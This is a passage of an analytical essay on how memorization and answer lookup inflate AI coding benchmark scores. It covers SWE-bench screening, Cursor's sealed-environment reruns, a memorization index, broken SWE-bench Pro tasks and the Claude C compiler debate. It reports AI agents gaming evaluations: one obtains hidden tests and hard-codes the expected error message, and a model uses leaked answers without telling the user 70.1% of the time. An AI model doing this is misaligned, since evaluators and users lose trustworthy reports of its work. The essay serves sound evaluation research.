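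The simulation by kmdupr33 uses the second row. Its notes describe it as a recreation of Anthropic's chart, but it filters each model by that model's own scores. Under Anthropic's rule, the same simulated tasks would give a very different chart, in which the false gain would nearly disappear as the filter became stricter. The average gap would be 10 points without a filter, about 4.5 points at a threshold of 0.7, 2.7 points at 0.5 and less than 1 point at 0.3.

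The objection is therefore correct, but it applies to a rule that Anthropic didn't use. It does give evaluators a good reason to publish the rule they apply, because "we removed the memorized problems" could describe either the second row or the third.

### What the screen could still miss

Even under Anthropic's rule, a weak detector can fail to remove a false gain. In the extreme case, if a detector assigned scores at random, each threshold would remove a random selection of tasks, the same ones for both models. The 10-point gap would stay at about 10 points at every threshold, just as it would if the improvement were real. Trying every threshold shows that a result doesn't depend on which threshold is chosen, but it doesn't show that the detector can recognise recall.

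A detector can also catch one kind of recall well and miss another. Suppose the newer model copies 30 of its 50 remembered fixes word for word and rewrites the other 20. The detector gives the copies high scores and the rewritten fixes very low ones. A moderate filter removes the 30 copies. Of the remaining 470 tasks, the newer model has solved 420 and the older one 400, a gap of 4.3 points. A much stricter filter also removes 270 ordinary tasks, which leaves the 20 rewritten fixes among only 200 tasks and brings the gap back to 10 points.

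Based on the published figures, memory could explain Mythos Preview's entire lead on Pro only if Anthropic's screen missed more than half of the recalled solutions. Removing 15% of the 731 problems takes out about 110 and leaves 621. A lead of 20.9 points on those 621 is about 130 problems, so the screen would have to have missed at least 130 recalled solutions. Even if all 110 removed problems were genuine cases of recall, it would have caught only 110 of 240, or 46%. Its catch rate would have been lower if it removed fewer problems or if some of the flags were false alarms.

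So recall could explain the whole lead on Pro only if the screen missed more than half of the cases, even though Anthropic chose the threshold to catch as many as possible. That seems unlikely, but model judges have missed a good share of true cases in other tests. It is much more plausible that undetected recall accounts for a few points of the lead.

Anthropic could measure the miss rate directly by training a copy of a model on the gold patches for some tasks, having the copy solve those tasks, and counting how many of the remembered solutions the screen misses. Screening solutions from a version of the model without that training would give the false alarm rate. The card says the detectors are imperfect but gives neither rate.

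### Later system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, gives Mythos 5 a score of 95.5% on Verified and refers readers to the Mythos Preview card for details of the memorization screening. It does not change the screening method or report new results from it.

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported 96.0% on Verified, and its SWE-bench section does not mention a screen. The SWE-bench section in Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 does not mention one either, and it no longer reports Verified. Both cards include DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks that its creators wrote from scratch to avoid contamination. If no solution existed before the benchmark, evaluators have less need to work out afterwards which answers the model had memorized.

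Anthropic also changed its description of Pro. In April, it said Pro's problems had "no public ground-truth leakage", meaning that the reference fixes were not public. By June, it said "reduced public ground-truth leakage". The earlier description was too strong, because an agent with internet access can often find these fixes.

### Cursor's audit of lookup

Cursor's AI auditor classified 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro as cases where the model had retrieved the fix. The auditor had each run's transcript but not its pass or fail result. Jain also reports how the model found the fixes.

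In 57% of the 731 runs, Opus 4.8 found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project history included in the test environment for the later change that fixed the bug.

In one of the Cursor runs Jain describes, an agent asked GitHub which files the accepted fix had changed, and GitHub's response also contains the changes themselves. Another agent found a copy of the benchmark online, with the gold patch and hidden tests. A third obtained the hidden tests and hard-coded the error message they checked for.

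An agent can realise that an answer exists without remembering the benchmark. One task came from a 2019 bug report for jq, a command-line tool for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the test environment, but that copy already included the fix and worked correctly. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem, and it started looking for the solution.

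Cursor repeated the tests in a sealed environment. It restored each project's history only for scoring and let agents reach only an approved list of sites for installing software packages. The table shows SWE-bench Multilingual results at each model's highest listed effort setting.

| Model | Normal environment | Sealed environment | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
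| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the normal environment but by only 6.0 in the sealed one, so about 60% of the newer model's apparent gain disappeared. This is much like the false gain in the simulation, except that the answers came from outside the model. Both models had the same access in the normal environment, but identical conditions don't make a comparison fair if one model is much more likely to look for the answer.

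On Pro, Composer 2.5 lost even more than Opus 4.8, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%, while Opus 4.6 again lost less than a point. Jain says Cursor doesn't consider Composer's normal Pro score reliable.

These drops are only a rough measure of how much lookup helped, because a sealed agent also loses legitimate resources such as online documentation. Agents also tried to find the answer more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping, so the wording of the prompt matters too. SWE-bench has since removed later changes from the project histories in its test environments, so agents in new runs should have fewer chances to find the answer there.

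The drop on Pro is harder to interpret because about 30% of its tasks are broken, by OpenAI's estimate. If a hidden test requires a detail that the description omits, looking up the fix may be the only reliable way to pass. Some of the points Opus 4.8 lost may come from such tasks, which are poor measures of its ability to program. Dropping a broken task for both models wouldn't show whether the newer one could have solved a fair version of it.

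### Why lookup needs transcripts

A model produces the same text whether it recalls the gold patch exactly or copies it exactly from GitHub. A screen that examines only patches can't distinguish the two, so it may count lookup as memorization.

Similarity scores can also miss cases where an agent looked up the fix, because the agent can rewrite what it read, just as agents rewrote whole projects and got low JPlag scores. But the transcript still shows the agent opening the page.

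A transcript also shows the order of events, which matters when a model both works out a fix and remembers it. Anthropic describes a run in which Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested a solution, then seemed to "recall" the gold patch at the end. Its final patch contained the gold patch's exact helper functions. This is good evidence that the model remembered the gold patch, but it may not have needed that memory to solve the problem.

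An evaluator could answer this by running the hidden tests on the code from just before the model switched. If that version passes, the model had solved the task without the remembered patch, and dropping the problem would discard a real success. If it fails, the model may have needed the patch to pass. The same test works when an agent looks up the fix, provided the evaluator saves the code before the agent opens the page containing it. If the agent looked up the fix before writing any code, the test can't show what it would have achieved without it, which is why Cursor's rerun in a sealed environment was necessary.

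Reading transcripts still involves judgment. A transcript can show that an agent requested a particular GitHub page, but whether the agent retrieved its solution there or only checked it is a matter of interpretation. Cursor's post gives no error rate for its auditor.

An evaluator can't rely on the agent to disclose what it found. For its September system card, Anthropic gave models coding tasks with the solution hidden in the workspace. The fix was in a newer release of the software, was in an earlier change that someone had reversed, or could be extracted from leftover build files. The models had no network access. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. That rate was lower than for Mythos Preview and Opus 5, and the sample was too small to distinguish it reliably from several other Claude models.

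This test also shows that blocking the internet isn't enough to rule out lookup. An evaluator has to search the workspace for copies of the fix, including in installed packages and build files, which are easy to overlook.

Recall may leave no trace in a transcript, because an agent that remembers a fix can write it without running a search or opening a file. Agents occasionally mention a remembered detail in their working notes, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`. To identify recall, an evaluator needs a sealed workspace, a transcript with no sign of lookup, and a patch containing details that independent solvers would rarely choose. If a model remembers only the idea behind a fix and writes ordinary code to implement it, the patch will contain no such details, and the evaluator won't be able to tell from the patch or the transcript that the model used its memory.

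## What memorization does to a capability claim

An evaluator can't always tell whether a model used its memory. How much that matters depends on whether the evaluator wants to conclude that the model can produce this program, can solve new problems of the same kind, is better than its predecessor, or made something new.

Memorization doesn't weaken the claim that a model can produce a particular program. A user who needs a function for reading dates gets one that works even if the model memorized it. A security team testing whether a model can produce a certain piece of malware has the same problem whether the model recites it or composes it. But the claim covers only that program and prompts similar to the one that worked.

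Memorization weakens the claim that a model can solve new problems of the same kind. Suppose a model passes 90 of 100 public tasks, but 30 of those 90 passes come from recalled answers. If it could have solved 10 of those 30 without recall, it would pass about 70% of equally hard new tasks, which may still be impressive.

Memorization distorts a comparison between a model and its predecessor when it raises one score more than the other. If recall adds 20 points to both scores, the gap between them is still about right. But the newer model usually gains more from recall because it trained later, when more copies of a public benchmark's solutions were online.

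The software around a model can also distort a comparison. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that GPT-5.4-nano scored 37.4% with a plain command line and 52.1% with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The larger GPT-5.4-mini went from 38.3% to 50.7%, so the two models swapped places, although the gaps between them were tiny.

A claim that a model made something new can fail if the model recited the program from memory, because the program already existed. But a program can have new text and an old design, as most human programs do. Anyone who claims that a model's work is new should therefore say which part is new.

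### Tasks whose answers the model can't have seen

An evaluator doesn't have to ask where a solution came from if the training data contains no solution to the task. One way to find such tasks is to choose those published after the model's training ended. LiveCodeBench, released in 2024, collects programming-contest problems with their publication dates so that evaluators can make this selection for each model. SWE-rebench applies the same idea to bug reports.

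A model can score lower on newer tasks for reasons other than memorization. Contest organisers may have made their problems harder, and projects may have adopted libraries the model has never seen. A second model with a later training cutoff helps separate these explanations. Suppose model A passes 80% of last year's tasks and 60% of this year's, which appeared after its training. Model B, trained after both sets came out, passes 85% and 77%. B's 8-point drop suggests that this year's tasks are harder. Exposure to last year's tasks in training may then explain about 12 of the 20 points A lost. But last year's solutions have had longer to spread, so B may also remember them better. In that case, the new tasks are less than 8 points harder and exposure explains more of A's drop.

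A recently published task can also have old parts. For example, a contest problem from last week may need a textbook algorithm. This doesn't undermine a claim that a model can solve contest problems, because human contestants use textbook algorithms too.

Evaluations can also use private code. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, SWE-bench Pro draws tasks from both public and private repositories. Solutions to the private tasks stay out of training data as long as nobody publishes them or trains on the evaluation's logs. But a company's internal code may be harder to work with than a popular open-source project, so a gap between public and private scores is no easier to interpret than a gap between old and new tasks. Outsiders also can't inspect private tasks for faults.

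The evaluator can instead keep a familiar task and change what counts as a correct answer. Anthropic did this with CharXiv, and its model did better on the altered questions than on the originals.

### An index of failures to adapt

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, rewrote short programming tasks automatically. They first called their measure the Memorization Risk Index and later renamed it the Harmful Memorization Index. It works as follows:

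1. GPT-5 changes one piece of logic in a task's reference solution and leaves the function's inputs alone.
2. GPT-5 rewrites the task description to match, keeping as much of the original wording as possible.
3. The model under test attempts both the original task and the rewritten one.
4. The researchers measure how closely its answer to the rewritten task resembles the *original* solution.

For example, `top_words` from the earlier section returns the most frequent words in a text. A rewritten task could ask for the least frequent ones. A model that reproduces the familiar solution, with `reverse=True` at the end, would fail.

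The index multiplies two components:

$$\text{index} = \text{similarity} \times \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{pass rate on rewritten tasks}}{\text{pass rate on original tasks}}\right)$$

The similarity is the average of two scores between 0 and 1, one comparing syntax trees and the other comparing the code's tokens. The second component is the relative drop in accuracy from the original tasks to the rewritten ones. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 fairly demanding Python tasks, Llama 4 Maverick passed 48.6% of the originals and about 29.4% of the rewritten versions, a relative drop of 0.395. Its average similarity was 0.236, and multiplying the two gives an index of 0.093.

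Reuse counts as harmful only when the model fails the altered task, because correct programs often share interfaces, boilerplate and standard algorithms. If accuracy doesn't drop, the index is zero, however similar the code is. Larger Qwen models often wrote answers at least as similar to the original solutions as the smaller models' answers, but they adapted better to the changes. A measure based only on similarity would have made the larger models look worse.

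The index was much lower on MBPP+, a set of 378 introductory tasks:

| Model | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.060 | 0.144 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.024 | 0.130 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.000 | 0.114 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B (specialised for code) | 0.035 | 0.118 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.008 | 0.093 |

These models are well behind current ones, so the figures are a poor guide to how a late-2026 model would do.

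The rewritten tasks might be harder than the originals. Four experienced programmers, who had not seen the models' results, judged 79% of the BigCodeBench rewrites to be about as hard as the originals, 11% harder and 10% easier. Even if Maverick had solved every one of the harder tasks before the change and none afterwards, that would explain only 11 of the 19 points it lost. However, models may not find the same tasks hard as programmers do. The researchers also had the same model reword the original descriptions without changing the task. Rewording caused an average relative drop of 5% on BigCodeBench, compared with 46% for the changes in logic, so the new wording is not the main cause of the drop.

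The similarity component is less convincing. Only one piece of logic changes, so even a correct answer to the rewritten task should resemble the original solution. A similar answer that fails may be a sensible attempt with an unrelated bug. The average similarity for the Llama models on BigCodeBench was below 0.25, which is far from a near copy. Running each failed answer on the original task's tests would be a more direct check. If the original task asked for the most frequent words and the rewritten one asks for the least frequent, a function that returns the most frequent words passes the old tests, and the model has evidently solved the familiar problem instead of the one in the prompt.

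The index can also rise without any memorization of the tested tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on solutions to four-fifths of BigCodeBench and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy on the original tasks rose from 25.9% to 27.6%, but its index rose from 0.072 to 0.182. The additional training didn't include the test tasks, so it must have strengthened the model's general habits. The researchers therefore say that a high index doesn't show whether a task was in the training data. The index is better evidence of whether a model can solve new problems, since a model that fails when a familiar task changes slightly probably can't solve new ones.

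### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro

A benchmark score is also unreliable if the tests are wrong. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI, which had recommended Pro after auditing Verified, later reviewed those tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

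The four kinds of fault were tests that required implementation details the prompt didn't mention, prompts that left out requirements nobody could reasonably have inferred, misleading prompts, and tests so incomplete that an unfinished fix could pass.

In one task, a function has to write table-of-contents entries. The prompt's example has one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that followed the example failed. Passing would not prove that a model had seen the answer. Code that joins several fields with spaces produces two spaces in a row when one field is empty, so a careless solution could pass by accident.

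The review's figures imply that models were passing some of the unfair tests. The agents' review attributed about 30 of the 200 broken tasks to incomplete tests, which make a task easier to pass. A model that simply followed the prompt could fail the other 170 or so. If it failed all of those but solved everything else, it would pass 561 tasks, or 76.7%. The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 26 of the 170. The total score doesn't show whether it guessed the project's conventions, got lucky, remembered the fix or looked it up.

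If 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, they can account for at most 30 points of the 57-point rise, and only if models went from failing all of them to passing all of them. The other 27 points would have to come from sound tasks. Lookup doesn't explain most of the rise, because Claude Opus 4.8 still scored 73.0%, about 50 points above the benchmark's starting score, when Cursor closed off the usual ways of finding the fix. Some of those 50 points could still come from recall.

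OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro. It now hopes for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, because bug reports and tests from open-source projects were never meant to be self-contained exercises. Anthropic's September system card already includes one benchmark with purpose-written tasks, DeepSWE, but if the solutions to those tasks become public, later models can train on them. Both companies also use internal benchmarks, which can stay out of training data for longer, but outsiders have to trust the company's account of the tasks' difficulty and quality.

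### A C compiler written without internet access

When a claim is about a program that already exists, nobody can rewrite the task or wait for a newer one. The best-known case of 2026 is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for the C language over two weeks in early 2026, for just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of Rust, another programming language, and can build a working version of the Linux kernel.

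Carlini called this a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access at any point. In the usual sense of the term, the programmers must also never have seen the original code, as was true of the engineer NEC hired. In a reader discussion four months earlier, LWN's *How to check copyright?* (2025), a commenter called farnz explained that if a model has trained on public code, its user can't offer lack of access as evidence that nothing was copied, but can still look for other evidence.

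The agents may also have been able to read other compilers' code while they worked. The Hacker News commenter fuhsnn reported that the agents' working directory contained the source code of several C compilers, including a small one called chibicc, as programs to test the new compiler on. Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, the project's README, lists another C compiler, TCC, among the programs the new compiler builds successfully, so the source of at least one compiler must have been available for testing. That doesn't show that an agent read it for ideas, but complete logs of which files the agents opened would help settle whether one did.

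The agents also had GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, as a reference. When they got stuck compiling the Linux kernel, Carlini had GCC compile most of its files and Claude's compiler the rest, so that a failure pointed to a small group of files. This helped the agents a great deal in finding bugs, but it didn't require them to see GCC's source code.

### Was the compiler a translation?

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, another major open-source compiler project, writes in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that the source code of GCC and LLVM was clearly in the training data and that "Claude effectively translated large swaths of them into Rust." He points out that the compiler's design resembles LLVM's and that both have an internal instruction called `GetElementPtr`.

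Carlini had told the agents to use static single assignment, a standard internal format in which each variable receives a value only once. LLVM uses it too, so a match on that feature isn't evidence of memorization. `GetElementPtr` strongly suggests that the model had learned about LLVM, because nothing about compiling C requires an instruction with that name. But the name also appears in LLVM's documentation and in many discussions of it, so it doesn't show that the agents translated LLVM's code. To show that, someone would have to match particular functions, including their arbitrary details, and compare them with independently written compilers. Lattner mentions reports that some of the standard header files closely resemble existing ones. Headers have to declare the names and types that C programs expect, so much of that resemblance may be unavoidable.

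Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by a veteran compiler developer, started from the same suspicion, because the code was so well organised that it looked like pieces of existing compilers. Searches for a selection of the code's comments found no matches, which makes large-scale verbatim copying less likely. The lack of matches is little evidence against translation, though, since a model that rewrites C++ in Rust can easily rewrite the comments as well.

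In a reply on the comp.compilers newsgroup, Waldek Hebisch (2026) observed that changing names and control structures is purely mechanical, so copied parts could look quite different from the original. But he also thought there are only a limited number of sensible ways to organise a compiler, so a familiar overall design is weak evidence of copying.

The compiler's mistakes are more informative. Shape of Code reports that it often fails to reject invalid programs, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole data structures. GCC rejects these programs, and a faithful translation of its front end would probably do the same. Regehr (2026), whose research group builds tools that test compilers with random programs, ran one of these tools on the compiler and found several basic errors in how it handled numbers. He writes, "I don't think we ever found a bug like this in GCC." These mistakes are evidence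 against a line-by-line translation of GCC, at least in the parts where they occurred. An agent could still have translated GCC loosely and introduced new mistakes while doing so.

According to fuhsnn, the compiler behaves like chibicc in about 30 unusual cases, and it is hard to believe that chibicc had no influence. Shared behaviour can be good evidence of influence, but the count of 30 may overstate the evidence. If many of the cases are invalid programs that both compilers accept, a single missing check could explain several of them. A natural control would be to run the same cases through other small C compilers whose authors had not used chibicc and count how many those compilers handle the way chibicc does.

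The programmer antirez argued that the agents' failures show they were not reciting memorized code. In Carlini's account, their assembler, which turns written machine instructions into bytes, was still buggy. Writing an assembler is mechanical work, and antirez thought memorized code should have helped most there. This argument is weaker now because, according to the README, the compiler uses its own assembler by default, and PostgreSQL, a large database system, passes all 237 of its regression tests when built this way. The assembler was apparently unfinished rather than beyond the model's ability. Even so, an agent that could recite a complete assembler would presumably not have started with a faulty one.

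antirez also ran a smaller experiment of his own, an emulator for the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. One Claude session collected documentation from the internet and reduced it to factual notes. He then deleted that session, so that no source code it had come across could carry over, and had a new one write the emulator offline. It took 20 to 30 minutes, adding one class of instructions at a time and fixing bugs along the way, and the result passed two demanding test suites. He then told fresh Claude and Codex sessions that the code was probably stolen and had them compare it with the major Z80 emulators. They found only standard techniques and details that the Z80 itself dictates.

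This clean room was more careful than the compiler's, but the models had still trained on public code, probably including Z80 emulators. The search for copying is also limited, because a low similarity score doesn't rule copying out. antirez suggests repeating the experiment without documentation, which would show roughly how much the model had already learned in training.

### What the compiler shows about Claude

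None of these disputes affects the claim that Opus 4.6 agents can produce a C compiler that builds Linux, given Carlini's tests and a copy of GCC to check against. Anyone can download and run the compiler.

Lattner doubted that the compiler would work well beyond the tests it was built to pass, but Regehr's experiment suggests he was too pessimistic. In an earlier test by someone else, the compiler had produced wrong results for 14 of 101 programs from one random program generator and 5 of 101 from another. After Regehr had Codex fix 11 bugs, he ran about 200,000 programs from each generator and found no more bugs. With 95% confidence, the repaired compiler gets fewer than about 1 in 67,000 such programs wrong. The generators cover only part of C, and Codex did the repairs, so this is evidence that the design was sound, but not that Opus had finished the compiler.

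Carlini gave the same project to earlier models, and their results support the claim that Opus 4.6 is better. Opus 4.5 could write a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. GCC and LLVM have been public for decades, so Opus 4.5 had presumably trained on them too, and that was evidently not enough. But Opus 4.6 might have memorized them better. A strict comparison would also have to give Opus 4.5 the same tools, including the system that used GCC to narrow down failures.

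The claim of novelty is the weakest. The Rust code may well be new as text, but Lattner found no new ideas in it and likened it to a good student team's textbook implementation. He also called it ridiculous to criticise the compiler for learning from earlier ones, since he had learned from GCC when building Clang, LLVM's C compiler. He defends the agents' work fairly, but in doing so concedes that it was not independent of earlier compilers.

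It is still unclear whether Claude can write compilers in general, because few languages have as many published compilers to learn from as C. A better test would be a compiler for an invented language with unfamiliar rules, running on a made-up processor. The agents could still use what they had learned about compilers, but they would have no existing compiler for that language to translate.
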